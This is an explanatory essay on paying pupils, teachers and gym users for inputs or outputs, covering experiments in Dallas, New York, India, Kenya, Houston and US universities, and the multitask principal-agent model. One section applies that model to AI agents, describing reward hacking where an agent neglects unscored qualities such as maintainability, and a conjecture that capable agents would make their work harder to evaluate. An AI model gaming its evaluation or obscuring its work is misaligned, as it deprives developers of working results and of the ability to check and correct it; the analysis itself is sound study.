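Fryer suspects that the Spanish-speaking pupils did worse because the programme encouraged them to read English books while they were still struggling with written Spanish. They read about 15 books each, six in English, although their schools taught them mostly in Spanish. The losses were concentrated among the weakest third of these pupils, which fits his explanation, but he had no direct test of it. A year later, the loss had disappeared, and the gain for the pupils tested in English had halved and was no longer significant.

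Washington is missing from the 2011 article. Its result was already fragile, because only 34 schools took part and the random draw left the two groups unbalanced. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds raised the estimated effect on reading from −0.041 (0.223) to 0.152 (0.092). The unadjusted estimate is so imprecise that the two don't really conflict, but Fryer himself called the change troubling.

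In September 2011, Allan and Fryer again listed the Washington result and still recommended that future programmes pay for inputs.

### What the experiments could detect

Fryer designed the experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, or almost two months of schooling. Experiments like that will usually miss an effect half as large. A small effect could still be worthwhile, because the payments cost little. Fryer calculates that an effect of 0.016 standard deviations in Chicago, or 0.0006 in Dallas, would be enough for a 5% return on the money, but no realistic school experiment could detect effects that small.

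The experiments produced much more precise estimates in some cities than in others. For seventh-grade reading in New York, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.04, so the payments are unlikely to have added more than two or three weeks of learning. For reading in Dallas as a whole, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.15. The evidence that payments did little is therefore stronger for output payments than for input payments.

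Some of the tests were also poor measures of what the payments might have changed. New York held its state tests in January and March, before the paid year was over. Chicago's test was a practice version of a college entrance exam, only loosely related to lessons, and pupils took it about four months after the payments ended. Paid pupils in Chicago did get slightly better grades than the control group, by 0.093 (0.057), and passed about half a course more, but both results were significant only at the 10% level. The payments may have helped some pupils narrowly pass without learning much.

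In New York, even the scores that pupils were paid for didn't improve. On the last paid mathematics test of the year, seventh graders in the paying schools scored 0.115 (0.047) lower than the control group.

In the Dallas experiment, Fryer's team could not find out how many books the control group read, so nobody knows how much extra reading the $2 payments produced. The paying schools also used a commercial reading program to run the quizzes, and the program itself might have helped, although two earlier experiments had found no clear effect from it.

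### Why paying for books might work better

Comparing the cities gives only weak evidence on whether paying for inputs works better than paying for outputs, because the pupils' ages, the payment amounts and the tests also differed. Fryer offers several explanations for why paying for books might have worked when paying for scores did not, but he calls this discussion speculative.

One possible explanation is that pupils don't know how to turn effort into scores. Seven researchers followed 12 New York pupils and their families and sat in on ten classrooms. The pupils loved the payments, and when one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously for paid tests every day. But when the researchers asked how to earn more on the next test, the pupils talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. None mentioned studying harder,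 doing homework or asking a teacher about something they hadn't understood. In Chicago, one girl replied "I never thought about it" when a researcher asked her group why they hadn't tried such things.

This kind of mistake can greatly weaken an output payment. Suppose an hour of practice would raise a fourth grader's score on a New York test by 10 percentage points. At 20 cents a point, the hour would earn her $2, as much as a Dallas pupil got for a book. If she believes the hour will add only 2 points, she will expect only 40 cents. Paying her $2 for the hour itself avoids this problem, but the school has to know that the practice works. If Fryer is right about the Spanish-speaking pupils, Dallas paid some children for reading that set them back.

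Another explanation is self-control. A present-biased pupil may put off studying tonight even though she knows it would raise her score in five weeks. A book quiz gives her a result as soon as she has finished the book. However, the Dallas schools handed out cheques only three times a year, while New York and Washington paid within days of checking what pupils had done. If self-control explains why paying for books worked better, the quick quiz result must have mattered, because the money came slowly.

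Pupils may also see test scores as largely luck. New York's computer tests gave harder questions to pupils who were answering correctly, so some pupils met material they had never covered in class. Fryer ranks reading books as the most predictable way to earn money, followed by grades and then test scores, and the effect sizes follow the same order. This unpredictability doesn't explain why pupils ignored activities, such as reading, that would have raised their scores on average.

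Finally, effort may raise scores only when a pupil also has a good teacher. Fryer tested this in New York by comparing pupils whose teachers had strong records of raising scores with pupils whose teachers had weak ones. In fourth-grade mathematics, the payments did more for pupils with the stronger teachers, but in seventh-grade mathematics they did more for pupils with the weaker ones.

Output payments do sometimes work. Fryer cites an experiment by Bettinger in Ohio, in which cash for test scores raised mathematics results by 0.13 standard deviations in grades three to six, but not results in other subjects. In Kenya, Kremer, Miguel and Thornton found that a scholarship for the top 15% of girls raised girls' scores by 0.19 standard deviations. It also raised boys' scores by 0.08, although boys couldn't win it.

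### A direct comparison in Indian classrooms

A fairer test would pay similar pupils in the same place for either the input or the output. Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, did this in 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune, where pupils in grades four to six were learning mathematics on tablets. All the pupils had the same practice modules in each of two units of about six weeks. A module gave instant feedback and ended only when the pupil had answered eight of the last ten questions correctly at the first attempt.

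Hirshleifer randomly assigned classrooms to one of three groups. Pupils in the input group earned points for progress on the modules, pupils in the output group earned points for correct answers on a test at the end of the unit, and the control group earned nothing. Pupils in either reward group could earn at most about 200 rupees' worth of points a unit, which they could spend in an online shop that sold items ranging from erasers to chess sets. A few days after the end-of-unit test, everyone took an unrewarded test, which Hirshleifer used to measure learning.

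| | Paid for modules | Paid for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the unpaid test, compared with no payment | 0.58 | 0.24 (not significant in most analyses) |
| Gain on the paid test | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Increase in work on the modules | 0.54 | None detected |
| Cost per pupil of a gain of 0.1 | $0.32 | $0.60 |

The gains are in standard deviations, and the difference of 0.34 between the two groups on the unpaid test was significant at the 5% level. Pupils who earned points for modules did at least as well on the paid test as pupils who earned points for that test. They didn't clearly spend longer on the modules, but they needed fewer questions to finish each one, which suggests they were concentrating harder.

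This narrows Fryer's idea that pupils don't know what to do. Teachers had assigned the modules to everyone, so pupils in the output group already had the right activity, but they put no more effort into it. They may not have realized how much careful practice would raise their scores, or they may have cared too little about a reward that was weeks away.

Hirshleifer had some evidence on the second possibility. Before the experiment, pupils made real choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and about 16% of those who answered consistently were present-biased. Paying for modules raised these pupils' scores by a further 0.28 standard deviations, while paying for the test had no extra effect on them. But pupils who showed no present bias also gained far more from the module payments than from the test payments, so present bias explains only part of the difference.

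The gains are very large for an educational experiment, partly because the unpaid test drew its questions from the same pools as the modules, so the input group had earned points for practising exactly what Hirshleifer later measured. The Dallas experiment was a harder test of paying pupils, since reading library books had to improve scores on a general reading exam. About a quarter of the Indian pupils missed the unpaid test, mostly because teachers kept those working below their grade level from taking it. The share was similar in all three groups, but the results may not apply to the weakest pupils.

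The modules were also an unusually good input to pay for, because the software could check them easily and pupils could finish one only by getting answers right. Hirshleifer acknowledges that mastering a module could count as an intermediate output. The Dallas quizzes were similar, because a pupil who turned the pages without taking anything in earned nothing. In both places, pupils earned money for a small result that came soon after the effort. Washington paid more purely for inputs, such as attendance and wearing uniforms, and the evidence for those payments is weaker.

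Hirshleifer describes one other direct comparison, by Mohanan and colleagues, who paid health workers for either inputs or outputs. Both kinds of payment worked equally well, but paying for inputs cost much less.

### Rewards on the day and a month later

Fryer's results don't rule out that pupils knew what to do but didn't find the money worth the effort. In *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, Levitt, List and colleagues (2016) tested rewards in a setting where pupils didn't need to know how to study. They offered pupils in and around Chicago rewards for beating their previous score on a routine computer test lasting 15 minutes to an hour. Pupils heard about the reward just before the test, so they could respond only by trying harder during it.

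Across more than 5,700 pupils, $20 paid immediately after the test raised scores by 0.07 to 0.15 standard deviations, while $10 had no detectable effect overall. The researchers estimated that the larger effects were equal to about five months of learning. The pupils can't have learned anything new, though, which means many of them had not been trying before. Fryer and Hirshleifer both avoid mistaking this kind of effort for learning by using an unpaid test as their main measure.

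These results also suggest why New York's payments may have been too weak. Levitt and colleagues paid $20 for any improvement, whereas a New York fourth grader who raised her score by 10 points earned only $2 more. She got $5 just for finishing each test, so ten tests would earn her $50, more than a third of the average pupil's earnings.

In one round of the experiment, some pupils heard that they would get their reward a month after the test. Some rewards were $20 and others were trophies that cost about $3. People often work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so in some classes pupils received the reward before the test and had to give it back if they didn't improve.

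| Reward | Effect if paid the same day | Effect if paid a month later |
|---|---|---|
| $20 after the test | 0.09 (0.06) | −0.03 (0.10) |
| Trophy after the test | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| $20 in advance, returned if no improvement | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.18 (0.12) |
| Trophy in advance, returned if no improvement | 0.27 (0.07) | −0.05 (0.10) |

In the delayed version of the last two rewards, the researchers collected everything after the test and gave it back a month later to the pupils who had improved.

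Levitt and colleagues conclude that delaying a reward removes its entire effect. Overall, delayed rewards did significantly worse than immediate ones, but only 462 pupils were in the delayed groups. For $20 given after the test, neither the immediate nor the delayed reward had an effect distinguishable from zero. The contrast between immediate and delayed rewards was clearest for trophies handed out in advance. In the next round, in the same Chicago schools, even immediate rewards had almost no effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

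If the delay did matter, one possible reason is impatience. The researchers calculate that this explanation would require pupils to discount the future by more than 800% a year. At 800%, $20 in a month is worth about $17 today. Pupils might also have doubted that strangers who turned up for a single test would return with the money. The walkers in Coimbatore had less reason to doubt they would be paid, because their payments came regularly for 12 weeks. Paying them monthly instead of daily made no detectable difference.

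Schools usually get state test results one or two months after pupils sit the tests, which delays payments for outputs. A teacher can check a book quiz or a page of sums the same afternoon, so it is easier to pay promptly for inputs, though slow payment may matter less than the Chicago results suggest.

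## Paying teachers and pupils for test scores, and the work that is not tested

A school that pays pupils for mathematics also wants them to read, and a school that pays teachers for exam results also wants them to teach things the exam doesn't cover. But a school can reward only what it can measure, whether it pays for inputs or outputs. When one task is rewarded and another isn't, people shift their effort to the rewarded one, which economists call the multitask problem.

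Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They started from an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid for scores to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

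### How pay moves effort between tasks

Suppose a teacher spends *t*₁ hours on skills that a test measures and *t*₂ hours on skills that it doesn't. Each hour on tested skills adds one point to her pupils' score, and the school pays her a salary plus *p* per point. The numbers and the exact form of her costs are only an illustration:

$$C(t_1,t_2) = \tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + k\,t_1 t_2 - 6t_1 - 6t_2$$

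The squared terms make each extra hour more tiring than the last. The final two terms are the satisfaction she gets from teaching, worth 6 an hour, which is why she teaches even on a flat salary. The number *k* describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If *k* is positive, an hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring, so they compete.

She adds hours of each kind until one more would cost her as much as it brings in. For tested work it brings in *p*, and for untested work it brings in nothing:

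$$t_1 + k\,t_2 - 6 = p, \qquad t_2 + k\,t_1 - 6 = 0$$

Solving these equations gives

$$t_1 = \frac{6}{1+k} + \frac{p}{1-k^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{6}{1+k} - \frac{k\,p}{1-k^2}$$

If *k* is 0.5 and the teacher gets only her salary, she spends four hours on tested skills and four on untested ones. If the school pays 3 per point, she spends eight hours on tested skills and two on untested ones. She works two hours longer in total but spends half as much time on untested skills.

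For every hour of tested work that the pay adds, pupils lose *k* hours of untested work. If the school values a tested hour at *b*₁ and an untested hour at *b*₂, each added tested hour has a net value of *b*₁ − *k b*₂. When scores measure tested work perfectly, the best payment per point is also *b*₁ − *k b*₂. The table takes *b*₁ to be 3.

| Value of an untested hour | Best payment if the tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | Best payment if they help each other (*k* = −0.5) |
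|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

When the tasks compete and an untested hour is worth 6, the school should pay a flat salary, even though the test is accurate and the teacher would respond strongly to pay. If untested work is worth still more, the formula gives a fine for good scores. The teacher could avoid the fine by letting scores fall, without losing anything herself, so a flat salary is still best.

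Scores also depend on luck, and a teacher who dislikes risk wants compensation for an uncertain income. If *r* measures her dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck, the best payment becomes

$$p = \frac{b_1 - k\,b_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-k^2)}$$

The conclusion reverses when *k* is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. Paying for tested skills then also leads teachers to teach more untested skills, and the right payment can exceed the value of the tested work.

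Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who cares about her total hours but not how she divides them between tasks. Any payment for the measured task, however small, then draws all her effort to it. They prove that a fixed wage is best if the unmeasured task is essential, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. On a fixed wage she works for as long as she enjoys it and will divide her time however the employer asks.

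They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, whereas a commercial buyer can specify and check quality. Similarly, a fast-food franchisee, who owns the store, keeps at least 90% of extra sales, while the manager of a company-owned store usually gets no bonus for sales or profit. These patterns fit the model, but they don't test it as directly as an experiment that randomly varied pay would.

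### A prize for Kenyan teachers

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports such an experiment in western Kenya. International Child Support (ICS), the charity behind the fertilizer trials, offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools in 1998 and 1999. The researchers had picked these schools at random from 100 that the Ministry of Education considered especially in need of help.

The prizes went to all the teachers of grades four to eight in schools with the highest average scores, or the largest improvements, on the district's exams. They ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. ICS worried that teachers would push weak pupils to drop out, so it counted every pupil enrolled at the start towards the average. It gave pupils who missed the exam 15 out of 100 in most subjects, probably less than they would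 have got by guessing.

ICS also set pupils a separate test that did not affect the prizes. In the second year it had mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, whereas nearly all the district's questions were multiple choice. The table gives differences from the comparison schools in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
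| Score used to award prizes | 0.13 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.06) |
| District exam, pupils who took it | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.14 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.07) |
| Test without prizes | 0.05 (0.04) | −0.02 (0.06) | Too few schools |

About two thirds of the second-year gain in the prize score came from getting more pupils to sit the exam, which cost them about $2. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate didn't change. The average mark was 38, so each extra pupil who sat the exam and did reasonably well added far more than the 15 points assigned to an absent pupil. ICS had designed this rule to protect weak pupils, but it gave teachers an easy way to raise their score.

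Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time in both groups of schools. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports showed no increase. Headmasters did report more exam preparation sessions. Between the year before the prizes and the second year of the programme, the share of classes with such sessions rose by about 8.5 percentage points more in the prize schools than in the others, from around 40%.

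Pupils seem to have learned exam technique in these sessions, where teachers told them not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. On the ICS English test, pupils in the prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on other questions. The gains were largest in a combined paper on geography, history and Christian religion, which rewards memorization.

This is good evidence that teachers aimed at the exam, but weaker evidence that other teaching suffered. The extra sessions took place outside normal lessons, and the researchers found no significant fall in anything they measured. The gap between the gains on the two tests could also be due to chance.

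It is also unclear how long the gains lasted. In NBER's *Teacher Incentives*, a summary of a 2003 draft, the test score gains "evaporated" when the programme ended. The published article is more cautious, because the later estimates are too imprecise to show whether pupils kept all of the gain or lost it. Glewwe and colleagues add that a permanent scheme might have given teachers more reason to invest in lasting learning.

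### Mathematics and reading in Houston

A Houston programme provides clearer evidence of harm to unrewarded subjects. It covered fifth graders (aged about ten or eleven) in 50 low-scoring schools during the 2010–11 school year. Fryer, Devi and Holden ranked the schools by past scores, paired schools next to each other on the list, and randomly chose one from each pair to receive payments (*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, 2016).

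Pupils earned $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered by practising on worksheets and then passing a short computer test. Their parents earned another $2 for each objective and $20 for each meeting with the teacher. Mathematics teachers earned $6 a meeting and could earn bonuses of up to $10,100 for their pupils' test results. On average, pupils received $227, parents $237 and teachers $1,116. The other schools got the same software without the payments.

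Pupils in the paying schools mastered two and a half times as many objectives as pupils in schools that did not pay. When the researchers raised the payment per objective for a few weeks without warning, the pace rose from 2.3 objectives a week at $2 to 5.8 at $6. Scores on the state mathematics test rose by 0.076 standard deviations (standard error 0.025), a small gain for so much extra practice. Only 105 of the software's 152 objectives matched the state's standards, and most of the gain came from the parts of the test that those 105 covered.

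Reading scores on the state test fell by 0.039 (0.027), which could be due to chance. On a separate national test, scores fell by 0.044 (0.023) in reading, 0.085 (0.028) in science and 0.055 (0.025) in social studies, while mathematics scores didn't change. The losses were about as large as the gains. However, the standard errors treat pupils in the same school as independent. When the researchers allowed for the teachers and other things these pupils share, most of the average effects were no longer significant.

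The differences between strong and weak pupils were more robust. The next table groups pupils by their mathematics scores before the programme and combines the state and national tests. Effects are in standard deviations.

| | Weakest fifth | Strongest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives mastered | 0.70 (0.05) | 1.75 (0.12) |
| Mathematics that year | No detectable effect | 0.18 (0.08) |
| Reading, science and social studies that year | −0.11 (0.05) | No detectable effect |
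| Mathematics two years later | −0.05 (0.06) | 0.33 (0.13) |
| Unrewarded subjects two years later | −0.14 (0.06) | 0.06 (0.08) |

The weakest pupils did the extra work but gained nothing from it in mathematics, and they fell behind in other subjects. The strongest pupils gained in mathematics without falling behind in other subjects.

Pupils and parents seem to have caused at least some of the shift. Parents in the paying schools were 12 percentage points more likely to say that they asked about mathematics more than reading, and pupils were 9 points more likely to prefer mathematics. The reading losses were concentrated in schools with separate teachers for the two subjects. If the only cause had been teachers spending more class time on mathematics, the losses should have been largest where one teacher taught both.

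An earlier version by the same researchers, *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (2012), put the fall in reading at about 0.08 and suggested why the harm might last. Pupils don't know how able they are, and they learn something about it by working harder. A weak pupil who practises a lot and still gets a poor mark may conclude that effort is pointless for her, and may carry that conclusion over to reading. One year after the payments stopped, the weakest fifth scored 0.22 lower in mathematics and 0.17 lower in reading than similar pupils in the other schools.

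The researchers acknowledge that these pupils may have stopped believing that work raises marks, rather than learned anything about their own ability. In the later version, which looks at scores two years after the payments, the weakest pupils show no significant loss in mathematics, so the explanation is less well supported than the finding of a loss in other subjects.

Fryer and colleagues compare Houston with the Washington programme, which paid pupils for five things. Over two years, scores in Washington rose by about 0.15 a year in reading and 0.14 in mathematics. Fryer and colleagues suggest that rewarding several tasks at once avoids displacing effort. The model would predict this, but the two cities also differed in the children's ages, the size of the payments and many other ways. The two-year gains in Washington are not quite statistically significant when the standard errors account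 for pupils sharing schools. The comparison also leaves out scores in science and other subjects, which could have shown whether effort was displaced.

### Gains in subjects that earned no reward

An experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had better results. Paying teachers for improvements in their pupils' test scores raised those scores. Pupils also did better in subjects that didn't count towards the bonuses, and on unfamiliar questions designed to test whether they understood the ideas. Glewwe and colleagues describe the experiment from a 2009 draft by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, who published the study in 2011.

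In India, as in Kenya, teachers did not attend more often, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The sessions may have been more useful in India, for example if they taught pupils to read a question carefully, which would help in any subject. In the model, this is a negative *k*, where effort on rewarded work makes the unrewarded work easier. Glewwe and colleagues also suggest that a prize based on a whole school's average may prompt only tricks that take little effort, while larger rewards for a teacher's own results may lead her to teach better. Differences in teachers' training could matter too.

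The Andhra Pradesh researchers caution that some of their questions were multiple choice, so exam technique might account for part of the gain in other subjects. Even so, the result shows that rewarding one subject does not always harm learning in the others. A payer can check whether it does by testing some of the unrewarded work, as researchers did in Kenya, Houston and Andhra Pradesh.

### Raising scores without teaching more

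Effort shifted from untested to tested work still produces something, such as better mathematics, but people can also raise scores in ways that produce nothing. In Virginia, David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that school districts served lunches with more calories on the days of important tests. In Kentucky, Daniel Koretz estimated that rewards for teachers raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined the rewards, but by much less on another test.

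Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in a 2003 study, cited by Glewwe and colleagues, that 4% to 5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat. Cheating increased after the city introduced high-stakes testing. A run of questions that every pupil in a class answers correctly is one sign that the teacher changed pupils' answers. Glewwe and colleagues looked for such runs in Kenya and found little evidence of them, although ICS disqualified one school in the first year because its teachers had colluded with the exam monitors.

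Cheating is another activity in the model. It takes the teacher little effort, raises the measured score and is worth nothing to the school. Stronger pay for scores makes cheating more attractive, which is a further reason to keep that pay weak. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that the best payment then has to balance the extra real work against the waste from cheating. Cheating also makes the test less informative, so the school may not find out that the payments have failed.

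### Scoring an AI agent on part of its work

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. For example, a developer might want an agent to write code that works and is easy for other programmers to maintain, but score only whether the code passes its tests. The agent must divide a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, between the two qualities.

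In their model, the developer's true weight on each quality is *w* and the evaluation's weight on a scored quality is *r*. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the developer's own goals, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

$$\text{scored: } \lambda r + (1-\lambda)w \qquad\qquad \text{unscored: } (1-\lambda)w$$

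Suppose *w* and *r* are both 1 and quality rises with the square root of effort, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the last. The best way to divide 100 units of effort is then 50 each.

| λ | Effort on passing tests | Effort on maintainability | Value lost compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |

Wang and Huang prove that the direction of this result holds generally. The evaluation leaves every unscored quality with a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight and every scored quality with a larger fraction. An agent with a fixed budget therefore shifts effort away from the unscored qualities, and the developer ends up worse off than with the best division of effort. The proof holds whatever training method produced the agent.

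They present this as a consequence of any evaluation that reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that the evaluation does not measure some qualities at all. A single score that weighed every quality correctly would also be one number, and an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that one score can give an agent feedback in only one direction, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. Such a score is hard to get, as it was for the schools.

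The fixed budget also rules out what seems to have happened in Kenya, where teachers added exam sessions to their usual lessons. The basic model doesn't allow one kind of effort to help another either, as may have happened in Andhra Pradesh. For instance, clean code can be easier to get through tests. Wang and Huang accept that such links would reduce the neglect of unscored qualities, but argue that some neglect would remain.

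They also propose an index for predicting which qualities an agent will neglect, equal to the weight it acts on divided by the true weight. Whether an agent neglects a quality depends on how that quality's index compares with the others, so the paper is wrong to claim that an agent puts too little effort into a scored quality whenever *r* is below *w*. If *r* is 0.9 in the example and λ is 0.5, the agent puts 78 units into passing tests, far more than the ideal 50, because maintainability has lost even more weight.

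When an agent uses many tools, such as a web browser and a code editor, each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to check and a hundred create at least 5,050. Two checks per tool would cover 36% of those qualities with ten tools and 4% with a hundred.

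The paper's assumptions imply that coverage falls, but they don't imply its claim that reward hacking must then grow without limit. In the square-root example, with every quality equally important and λ at 0.5, the developer loses 5.7% of the possible value at 36% coverage and only 1.7% at 4%, because a few scored qualities can't draw much effort away from thousands of others. With λ at 0.9, the loss rises from 30% to 39%, but it shrinks again if coverage falls far enough.

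Wang and Huang ran no experiments, but they propose giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores. They also conjecture, and say they have not proved, that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, much as some teachers altered the evidence instead of teaching.

Weakening incentive pay, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, would also work less well for some AI agents than for teachers. In their account, a teacher on a flat salary still teaches untested skills because she finds it satisfying. The only comparable motive in Wang and Huang's model is the agent's remaining weight on the developer's goals, 1 − λ. An agent with a λ of 1 would put no effort into maintainability however small the reward for passing tests, so the developer would have to find a way to score maintainability too.

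## Gym and study payments after the money stops

Temporary payments for exercise or studying are much better value if people keep going after the payments end. Otherwise, the payer has to keep paying for as long as the activity matters. The fertilizer discount in Kenya had no such lasting effect, but exercise and studying may get easier with practice, unlike buying fertilizer.

There are three main predictions about what people do when the payments end. They may go back to exercising or studying as much as they did before, because the extra effort was worthwhile only while they were paid. They may keep going, because repetition has formed a habit. Or they may do less than they did before anyone paid them, which is called crowding out. The idea is that people who used to exercise for its own sake come to feel that they do it for the money, and lose their reason to continue when the money stops.

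Suppose a gym visit has a later benefit of 15. A woman with a beta of 0.6 values that benefit at 9 now, so she goes only if the effort is 9 or less on the same scale. The table shows how each prediction works for her.

| Prediction | Cost of a visit before the payment | What the payment changes | Cost of a visit afterwards | Does she go afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old level | 10 | Nothing lasting | 10 | No, as before |
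| Habit | 10 | Visits become easier or more enjoyable | 8 | Yes, although she didn't before |
| Crowding out | 8 | She no longer enjoys exercise for its own sake | 10 | No, although she did before |

Economists usually model habits with a theory by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in which past exercise builds up a stock, *S*, that wears off at a rate *d*. More exercise today leads to more exercise later if

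$$(\sigma + 2d)\,U_{cS} > -U_{SS}$$

Here σ is the person's impatience, and *U*<sub>cS</sub> is how much a larger stock adds to the pleasure of another visit. The term on the right is how quickly the value of extra stock falls as the stock grows. Someone who is already fit gains less from more training, and so has a reason to train less. A habit forms if the added pleasure outweighs this effect.

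### Eight visits in a month

In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) tested these predictions on students whose university fees already covered gym membership. They recruited 120 students at the University of Chicago without mentioning exercise and gave all of them a handout on its benefits. A control group of 40 had no further tasks in the gym study. The other 80 earned $25 for going to the gym at least once in the following week. Half of these 80 could then earn another $100 by going at least eight more times over the next four weeks. Swipe cards recorded the students' visits for eight weeks before the payments and seven weeks after.

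The second study gave every student the same amount, because an extra $100 might itself change how students spend their time. At the University of California, San Diego, 156 students completed the study, and each received $175 for attending three sessions of body measurements. The researchers also required some students to visit the gym once in a month and others eight times. They tracked attendance for 12 weeks before that month and 13 weeks after.

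The next table shows average visits per week before and after. Regulars are students who already went at least once a week.

| Group | Everyone | Students who were not regulars | Regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, no visits required | 0.59 to 0.56 | 0.06 to 0.05 | 1.84 to 1.77 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1.87 to 1.83 |
| Chicago, eight more visits | 0.60 to 1.24 | 0.10 to 1.09 | 1.64 to 1.57 |
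| San Diego, no visits required | 0.81 to 1.10 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 2.43 to 2.68 |
| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 to 0.87 | 0.19 to 0.40 | 2.05 to 2.49 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 to 1.46 | 0.20 to 1.41 | 1.90 to 1.71 |

In both places, students required to make eight visits raised their attendance by about two thirds of a visit a week more than the control group did. The whole gain came from students who had not been regulars, about half of whom became regulars (12 of 27 in Chicago and 26 of 49 in San Diego). Requiring a single visit did little, which suggests that one-off nuisances, such as finding the changing rooms, were not the only obstacle.

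The evidence for crowding out is weak. San Diego regulars with the eight-visit requirement went slightly less often afterwards, while regulars in the other two groups went more often. But only 11 regulars had that requirement, and the difference was at most marginally significant. Regulars in Chicago showed no such pattern.

Attendance didn't noticeably decline in the weeks after the payments. In San Diego it fell by 0.010 visits each week, which could easily be chance. Charness and Gneezy calculate that at this rate the gain would take 120 weeks to disappear, but they observed only 13 of those weeks because their permission to collect the data ended with the academic year.

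It is also uncertain how much the San Diego students' total exercise increased. Their weight fell by an average of 0.34 kilograms over 20 weeks, while the control group's rose by 0.57. That gap is about what 15 extra gym sessions would produce. However, in exercise diaries covering the paid month, the eight-visit group reported 8.6 days of exercise and the control group 7.9, which would mean the payments added little exercise. The researchers suspect that the diaries were unreliable.

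### The same payment at Berkeley

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, and followed people for longer. They chose students and staff who said they did not regularly go to a gym, because people like this had changed their habits in the earlier studies. Everyone could earn $25 for one visit. A random half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks, and 43 of the 54 people from that half in the final sample did.

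Over the eight weeks after the payments ended, the paid group made 0.188 more gym visits a week than the control group (standard error 0.095). This roughly doubled their attendance, but the same analysis of the Chicago data gives a larger increase, of 0.640 visits a week. Hardly anyone went to the gym during the four-week winter break, and in the four months after it, attendance no longer differed significantly between the two groups.

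The model suggests how a break could end a habit. Suppose that a visit takes the woman in the example 8 units of effort after a month of practice, and that this rises again by 0.3 for every week she misses. After a four-week holiday a visit takes 9.2 units, just above the 9 she is willing to bear, so she doesn't go back, and the effort needed keeps rising.

But the payments may not have created a habit in the first place. März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, argues that Acland and Levy misreported some of their estimates and that the correct ones do not confirm any lasting effect. The original result was only just significant at the 5% level, so a small correction would be enough to make it insignificant. The comment appeared in the same journal as the study, and Uri Gneezy accepted it as editor even though it weakened support for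 his own finding.

Acland and Levy also measured how often people expected to go to the gym. Immediately before and after the paid month, they asked participants to value coupons that paid between $1 and $7 for every gym visit in a specific later week. Someone who values a $2-per-visit coupon at $6 apparently expects to go about three times. The researchers also asked people how often they would go if they had the coupon, and the two methods gave similar answers. Before the paid month, people predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they later made, and after it they still predicted two to four times as many.

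März's correction doesn't affect this finding, which doesn't depend on whether a habit formed. The finding fits naive present bias, although people may also have underestimated how busy they would be later in the semester. Acland and Levy also concluded that people had failed to foresee their new habit, but if März is right, those people were correct not to expect one.

Most participants later received one of the coupons to keep. Even $1 a visit seemed to raise attendance by about 0.6 visits that week, and $7 raised it by about 2.4. The groups were small and the $1 result was significant only at the 10% level, but it doesn't support the idea that a tiny payment discourages people from going while it is on offer.

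### A commitment contract after the payments

Students' exercise habits may not generalize to people with full-time jobs, because students have free time and a gym nearby. In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large company in the American Midwest that had its own gym. They randomly offered some employees $10 a visit for up to three visits a week over four weeks, plus free membership for the month and $20 for joining.

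The payments doubled weekly gym attendance, from about 20% of employees to about 40% during the paid month. The researchers estimate that at least 70% of the increase was new exercise and that the rest replaced workouts elsewhere. Only a quarter of the increase was left one month after the payments stopped, and most of that was gone by the second month.

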